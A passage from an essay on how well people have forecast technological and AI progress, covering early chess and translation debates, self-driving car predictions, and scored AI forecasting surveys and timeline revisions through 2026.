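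He also objects to yes-or-no questions such as whether computers can play chess, since some could play to some degree. He accuses Dreyfus of drawing conclusions about all possible computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. If the pessimists made that mistake, they extrapolated too little.

Papert's most famous evidence was a chess game in which Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, had beaten Dreyfus. In October 1967, Papert told a conference that the program had reached the level of a talented player with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel was due to speak the next day and had planned to argue that playing the first six or seven moves well doesn't show that a computer can play the rest of the game. According to Forbes, he gave the example anyway, but told the audience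 that Papert's news seemed to have proved him wrong and that he was happy to hear it.

Bar-Hillel then went to MIT to play the program himself. It played standard opening moves, each within a second or so. On the tenth move, he deliberately made a move that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and made such a bad mistake that he was clearly going to win.

Both sides could therefore cite a game against Greenblatt's program. One game is weak evidence of a player's strength, and a record of many games against opponents of known ability would have given both men better evidence. But Bar-Hillel's game also showed where the program's good moves had come from, which the result alone would not have shown.

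### How chess and translation arrived

Dreyfus's doubts about what digital computers could do went too far, since machines now play chess better than any person and translate well enough for everyday use. But machines reached these two goals by different methods, and the first successes were a better guide to one method than to the other.

Papert's question about capacity turned out to be the right one for chess. Deep Blue searched through possible moves, as the early programs had, but it had far better hardware and much more chess knowledge, and it examined up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had argued that good players rely on a kind of awareness that no program could have. Deep Blue won without that awareness, though Dreyfus may have been right that good players rely on it.

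Translation needed a new approach, in which programs learned from millions of sentences that people had already translated instead of following hand-written rules. These systems kept almost nothing from the 1954 demonstration. Macklovitch (1996) still sided with Bar-Hillel in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, and that judgement has held up well for hand-written rules. Language models now usually get sentences like the one about the playpen right without being given a rule about the size of boxes.

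A forecaster in 1954 could not have known that machines would one day learn to translate from very large numbers of examples, but she could have asked whether the rules in the Georgetown demonstration would work on sentences its team hadn't chosen. If they worked poorly, she would have had good reason to expect a long wait, but not to conclude that machine translation would never succeed.

### Self-driving cars

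In the history of self-driving cars, rapid progress followed some first successes and long delays followed others. In March 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered less than eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. A forecast after the first race of a tenfold improvement within two years would have been right.

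Forecasts for ordinary roads were less accurate. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. Tesla started carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in a small number of cars with an employee on board.

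By spring 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and it has since expanded to other cities. Brin's forecast was three years too early if a service in one area counts. If he meant that people in most places would have the choice, it has still not come true in late 2026, when people drive nearly all of the world's cars. Musk gave a number and a year, so his forecast doesn't have this ambiguity.

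### The argument from nines

A convincing demonstration can come years before a product. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had taken a practically perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014. In his view, a system that works 90 per cent of the time has only its first "nine", and going from 90 to 99 per cent takes about as much work again, as does going from 99 to 99.9. He said his team got through perhaps two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla.

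The table shows why passengers might not notice this. It counts a mile as a success if the car needs no human help.

| Miles driven without help | Average distance between rescues | Chance of 100 miles without a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 miles | 0.003% |
| 99% | 100 miles | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 miles | 90% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 miles | 99% |
| 99.999% | 100,000 miles | 99.9% |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 miles | 99.99% |

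Suppose each new row takes two years of work. Over the first four years, someone who takes a 100-mile test ride sees the car go from hopeless to nearly flawless. If the company needs a car that goes a million miles between rescues, it needs another six years, during which the test rides will hardly seem to improve. The passenger who expects to buy the car next year has seen real progress, but a 100-mile ride is too short to show how much work is left.

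Bar-Hillel thought the later steps were bigger than the first, while Karpathy says the steps are about equal in size but there are many of them. Karpathy's view is close to assuming steady progress in log-odds, the assumption that made an optimistic forecast for the shirt-folding robot correct. But a self-driving car needs more nines of reliability than that robot, because a household can tolerate one spoiled shirt in a hundred, while nobody would accept a car that needed rescuing every hundred miles.

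The rule that each extra nine of reliability takes equal work is an engineer's impression, and it may not hold elsewhere. A better method might add several nines at once, and a company that doubles its staff might do the same work in less time. The last nines might also be harder than the earlier ones, because the remaining failures are rare and engineers have to drive a very long way to see them. Forecasters who use this argument would need the dates on which a system reached several successive nines, measured under the same conditions.

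### Which cases people retell

These stories were passed down because people thought they were worth telling, which favours bold forecasts that failed over those that came true and soon looked obvious. Dreyfus's own report contains examples of rapid progress that receive little attention. In 1957, a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw proved 38 of 52 theorems in logic. A later program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes, which Dreyfus mentions in brackets. A draughts program that played "a fairly interesting game" in 1955 beat a former champion of Connecticut after several improvements.

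In 1954, a magazine writer compared the Georgetown demonstration to the Wright brothers' first powered flight at Kitty Hawk, to stress how much work was left. But aviation advanced quickly after Kitty Hawk. The brothers' longest flight on that day in December 1903 covered 852 feet, and in October 1905 they flew 24 miles, about 150 times as far. Someone who saw the 1903 flight and predicted a tenfold increase in distance by 1905 would have been much too cautious.

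Choosing the aeroplane as an example after seeing how it turned out is no fairer than choosing Georgetown. Even a complete list of public forecasts might be unbalanced, because people have reasons to publish some forecasts and withhold others. *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), a letter to the journal that published their lecture, mockingly advises anyone who wants honour as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions."

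Old cases may also lose their value as evidence. A reviewer of Dreyfus's later work argued in The New York Review of Books that AI researchers had become more cautious and changed their methods, so the boasts and disappointments he listed mattered less and less for judging the field's prospects. This is fair, but people can say the same about every new method, including those that later disappoint.

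A better check starts with a list written before the outcomes were known. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002. The panel judged that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true on time, but that about 80 per cent of those in computers and communications had. Kahn and Wiener therefore expected too much overall, though much less so in the field where progress was fastest. Their list mixes technologies that already had a first success with others that didn't, so testing the claim would require scoring the two groups separately.

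## What AI forecasts since 2022 show

Since 2022, several groups have written down forecasts about AI, much as Kahn and Wiener wrote down theirs in 1967. Many of the deadlines have now passed. Most of these forecasts, including some made soon after a first success, underestimated progress on AI tests.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate or another of the tournament's subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to the 38 questions that had an outcome by mid-2025.

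Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the chance that each group had given to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
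| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes in the table weren't independent, because better language models could bring about all of them, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

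The same people expected too much of green technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. They already worked on a tiny scale in 2022, so this is a fairly clean example of people seeing a first success and expecting far too much growth. But people in the same tournament expected too little of AI, so it is hard to believe that one general habit always pushes forecasts in the same direction.

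Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to its questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

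### The survey that o3 interrupted

In December 2024, while a survey about AI progress in 2025 was open, OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). The survey ran from 30 November to 20 January and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it.

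Most of these forecasters had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. So if anyone over-extrapolates about AI, it is likely to be people like them. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
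| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

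The FrontierMath forecast looks perfect only because two errors cancelled out. When the survey opened, AI systems could solve almost none of the problems, and early respondents expected a score of about 11 per cent by the end of 2025. OpenAI then reported 24 per cent for o3, and later respondents expected about 51 per cent. Forecasts were therefore far too low after the first few solved problems and somewhat too high after the first big jump. By the error-on-revision test, the later group's median was about 40 points higher than the earlier group's, when 30 points higher would have been right.

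Some of that excess came from a starting figure that was too high. OpenAI's own measurement put o3 at 24 per cent, but Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the final result, put it at about 18.7 per cent. The later group expected the score to grow from 24 per cent by a factor of 2.1 in a year. It grew from 18.7 per cent by a factor of 2.2, so their estimate of the pace was nearly right. The two groups were different people, so the change between their forecasts doesn't quite show anyone changing their mind.

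It is still the closest thing to a direct test of the claim, and one person's account fits it well. Epoch AI's analyst thought in May 2025 that a score of 75 per cent by December wasn't an unreasonable forecast, and now counts overreacting to o3 as one of two mistakes behind that view.

Other errors in the table also have ordinary explanations. The survey's organisers told people that the best Cybench score was 35 per cent, unaware that an American government institute had already measured 45 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters argued that scores rise fast once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and their forecasts were too high. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.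 A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84 per cent. This limit isn't firm, because models have between them passed 87 per cent of the problems, perhaps helped by having seen some of them in training. Still, a forecast of 88 per cent may have been too high because of the faulty tests, not because it overestimated the models.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, entered her predictions a week before the o3 announcement. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her predictions were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low for revenue.

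The boldest well-known forecast of the period was AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. This is modest over-extrapolation, far smaller than a tenfold overestimate.

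### One solved problem out of fifteen

The institute behind the 2022 tournament now also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

The panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, almost exactly when AI models first solved any of its problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the results, and a reader's comment below it adds that the section had fifteen problems, of which the four best models had solved one each. The median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026,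 or about two problems, and 33 per cent, or five problems, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five soon after the survey closed.

Fifteen problems is a very small test, so luck could have helped. But if GPT-5.2 had only a one-in-fifteen chance on each problem, it would solve five or more about 0.2 per cent of the time, so luck alone is a poor explanation. The reader's objection is stronger, because the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do. A model with a three-in-fifteen chance on each problem would solve five or more about 16 per cent of the time. The experts' forecast was still too low, but perhaps by less than a result arriving five years early suggests.

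In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR needs time to test a model, so part of this miss is probably due to old data rather than to forecasters being slow to change their views.

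The largest forecasting error is in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The standing panel expected faster progress, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated it, and that could take years.

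Todd had expected a best FrontierMath score of 32 per cent at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He attributes his error partly to thinking in percentage points, without fully taking in that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. He also wasn't sure that the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is trend damping, and it would have been the right choice if progress had slowed.

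Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He had publicly argued that AGI was possible by 2030, so he has some stake in this conclusion. But he quantifies his own forecasting errors, and the institute's figures also support his conclusion.

### Ranges that were too narrow

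A forecaster can be overconfident without leaning towards fast or slow progress. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, including whether they would be able to buy a robot that does their laundry. When the answer was a number, he asked for a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain it.

Before any deadline had passed, Carlini could already see that people were overconfident in their forecasts. One question asked them to give a range for the share of participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Some people gave low ranges, others gave high ones, and most ranges were narrow. No single value fell inside more than half of them, so at least half of these people will be wrong whatever happens. They could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0 to 100 per cent. Carlini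 saw the same overconfidence on the other questions, both in people who expect mass unemployment and in people who think AI is a fad.

Respondents to the 2025 survey did better. They could add a range that they were 80 per cent sure contained the result, and about 77 per cent of these ranges did, averaged over the seven questions in the table above. The share was lowest for revenue, at 58 per cent. Fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

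### From almost nothing to almost everything

Two recent benchmarks show how wrong it can be to expect little after a low first score. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in that collection. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

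The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of all its problems. A wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked wrong, so the errors could have lowered the earlier score. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error made its problem impossible to pass, the 2025 score would be about 9 per cent on the problems without errors. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise.

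ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of 0.50 per cent at its release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Someone who predicted in March that the best score would rise tenfold by September would have expected 5 per cent, but it rose about 125-fold.

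The 62.7 per cent score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the model's memory. With a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. A forecaster who judged the model correctly could therefore still miss "the ARC-AGI-3 score" by 37 points by assuming the other harness.

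These two tests can't be treated as typical first successes. People who design AI benchmarks choose problems that current systems just fail to solve, because they would learn nothing for years from a test that was far too hard. A score near zero on such a test may only mean that the designers judged the difficulty well. Everyday tasks such as laundry were not designed to be just beyond the ability of robots in 2026. AI companies also train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind, which improves performance on those benchmarks faster than on other tasks. In addition, these two tests are famous because their scores rose so fast. A fair count would include every benchmark whose best first score was under 5 per cent and record its best score a year later.

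### What happened outside the tests

Companies' use of AI has grown more slowly than AI's benchmark scores. In answer to the same Census Bureau question, about 18 per cent of American firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published these figures in August 2026. At that rate of growth, half of firms would be using AI in early 2031. Someone who expected offices to change as quickly as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did would have been badly wrong.

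A yes-or-no question about AI use doesn't measure how much each firm uses it, though. A firm that bought one chatbot subscription in November and had AI writing most of its software by July counts as one user both times. Revenue does reflect this kind of growth, and forecasters underestimated it. The 2025 survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling a better one, $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the actual rate had passed $100 billion by July.

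According to Todd, most of the panel also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. They expected it to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Forecasters can therefore underestimate what AI can do and what customers will pay for it, yet be right about the economy in the same year.

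The clearest overestimate was of public concern about technology. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted that 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. The respondents may have assumed that other people would soon be as impressed or worried as they were.

### Dates that moved out and back

The expected date of AGI has been publicly revised more often than most of these forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that follows AI closely, expected dates shifted three times in little over a year. They became earlier after OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. In the second half of 2025 they became later than they had been before those models. By February 2026 they were getting earlier again.

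Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gives dated figures for part of this sequence. The last row comes from the site's own question list, dated 26 July 2026.

| Date of forecast | Median date for the first general AI system | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |

The median moved 28 months later during 2025, and by July 2026 it had moved 13 months back.

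One reason for the change in 2025 was that training models to reason about mathematics and code mostly hadn't made them good at messier work, such as organising an event, as many had hoped. Another was the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Earlier models had been given almost no time to think. Companies could increase that to a minute per question, but there weren't enough chips in the world to increase it to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary use. If Ord is right, the first improvement was large because models started with almost no thinking time, and companies couldn't repeat it for the same reason.

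That argument has since weakened. Costs fell quickly, from $4,500 a question for OpenAI's late-2024 result on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to $11 when the company matched that result a year later. 80,000 Hours also points out that companies have so far found something new to scale up whenever an old method stopped producing gains.

Reactions to GPT-5, released in August 2025, depended heavily on what people had hoped for. It sat in the middle of the trend since 2024 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, yet a common view in the media and universities was that it had failed and that progress had more or less stopped. The coding agents of late 2025 followed, which write and test software with little supervision. *November Inflection* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved gradually but crossed "an invisible capability line" and could then handle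 much harder problems. It adds that the Christmas holidays gave busy programmers time to try them. Steady improvement can easily feel like a leap when it makes a tool useful just as people have time to try it.

80,000 Hours thinks that opinion probably overshot in both directions. That is plausible, but the reversals don't prove it. Forecasters who respond correctly to signs of faster progress, and then to signs of slower progress, will also reverse themselves. If each revision is equally likely to move the forecast date earlier or later, three revisions in a row will alternate in direction a quarter of the time. Proving overreaction would take many such sequences and a known outcome. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can say which of the three dates in the table was closest.

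Forecasters may revise a date because they have corrected their model rather than in response to news. The AI 2027 team wrote a story in which AI masters coding in 2027, although they expected this about a year and a half later. They then corrected their model to account for new improvements becoming harder to find, which added one to two years. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the team's timelines were "slightly shorter" by August, but the team had again changed both its model and its evidence. Someone who saw only the dates could easily mistake a correction to the model for a change in the team's mood.

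Most forecasters in one survey changed their minds only a little between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters both times how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where 7 is the credit card and 8 is electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants moved by one point or less.

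### Whether to "update all the way"

For years, some forecasters have revised their AI timelines only toward earlier dates. On the Epoch AI podcast in 2025, Matthew Barnett asked Ege Erdil whether anything in the past three years had made him expect transformative AI much later. If every revision had made the date earlier, Barnett said, the pattern was predictable, and perhaps Erdil should "update all the way" and adopt Barnett's shorter timelines now.

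There is a sound principle behind this. A forecaster who uses information well can't know which way she will revise next. If $P_t$ is the probability that she gives today and $P_{t+1}$ the one that she will give next year, then

$$E[P_{t+1} \mid \text{what she knows today}] = P_t$$

so on average she expects next year's forecast to equal this year's. If she already knows that she will probably end up higher, by more than she might end up lower, she should go higher today.

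But the principle is about averages, so a run of revisions in one direction doesn't necessarily break it. Suppose the engineer gives her laundry robot a 20 per cent chance of ever reaching the market. A trial next year will either succeed, which would raise her forecast to 50 per cent, or fail, which would lower it to 12.5 per cent. If the trial has a 20 per cent chance of success, the average is $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 12.5 = 20$, which equals her current forecast. But there is an 80 per cent chance that she will lower it. If every later trial has the same odds, there is a 51 per cent chance that she will lower her forecast three times running without having made a mistake. To find a bias, we would have to add up the sizes of the revisions as well as count their directions.

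Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. Years earlier, before he knew much about AI, he might have said that economic growth of 30 per cent a year was 200 years away. In November 2023, he gave 40 years for an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely, and about a year and a half later he gave 30. The first change came mainly from learning about the subject, so only the second was a response to news. Barnett, who had started from a date late in this century, suggested that their forecasts might have been moving in the same way from different starting points.

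Erdil admitted that he had underestimated AI progress in two forecasts. He had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the leading companies to need ten years to reach revenues of $30 to $100 billion. The revenue error mattered more to him because revenue is harder to dispute than an impressive answer to a mathematics problem.

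Barnett's advice also leaves unclear how far to shorten a forecast. "All the way" could mean to his own median for the abilities needed for explosive growth, which was 10 to 15 years, or to Daniel Kokotajlo's far shorter timelines, which Barnett did not accept. If someone's past revisions were each about five years too small, the sensible correction is to take about five more years off. Anyone who had treated the excitement of early 2025 as a one-way trend, and shortened their forecast ahead of it, would have seen the Metaculus date move later over the rest of that year.

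### Abilities still at zero

Erdil also wrote the March 2025 Epoch AI newsletter that criticises predicting AI's future from what it can already do. His main objection is that people who do this expect too little, because they imagine a better version of today's systems and overlook the things AI can't do at all yet. He gives the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It doesn't mention programming, mathematics or making pictures, which were among the most important abilities nine years later.

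Erdil finds the same problem in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 per cent to economic output in ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20 per cent of work tasks that language models might affect, and assumes that automating them will pay off in 23 per cent of cases. That leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks, and cutting their costs by around 15 per cent gives a gain of about 0.8 per cent on Erdil's rough arithmetic. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but he objects to holding the 20 per cent fixed for a decade. If AI could do three times as many tasks, the gain would be three times as large even if nothing else changed.

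For abilities that AI does not yet show at all, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which shows that a machine of a certain size can have them. He argues that AI still lacks a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take between $10^{30}$ computing operations, his upper estimate of the total used on AI so far, and $10^{45}$, the most that evolution could have used. If the method is equally likely to be found within each factor of ten in that range, and total computing grows 1,000-fold by 2030, researchers will cover three of the fifteen factors. That gives a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he halves to 10 per cent because the model may be wrong. The result depends heavily on the upper limit, and there is very little evidence on whether each factor of ten is equally likely.

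He thinks that extending a trend works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and that reasoning from a task's difficulty works better for the rest. A first success moves a task from the second group to the first. Before a machine first folds a shirt, a forecaster can only consider how hard folding shirts is for a machine. Afterwards she can start recording a trend, though she will need several more results before she can learn much from it. She still has to forecast fetching and sorting the laundry from their difficulty.

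Despite this argument, Erdil doesn't expect AGI soon. A month later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30 per cent chance that it takes ten years or less. He asked people who expect it sooner which trend they are extending, since no benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, and "impressiveness" has no scale. He used the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. At its average growth rate, this revenue would match the world's wages for remote work in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow, as it usually does in large companies. He noted that Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen in a straight line since early 2023, by about $20 billion every quarter.

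Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed so far. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company's latest quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion, up 106 per cent in a year. Annualised, that is a rise of about $198 billion, compared with the $80 billion implied by Erdil's straight line. But one year can't settle a twenty-year forecast. Erdil's precedent is internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year, on average, from 1990 to 2000 but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.
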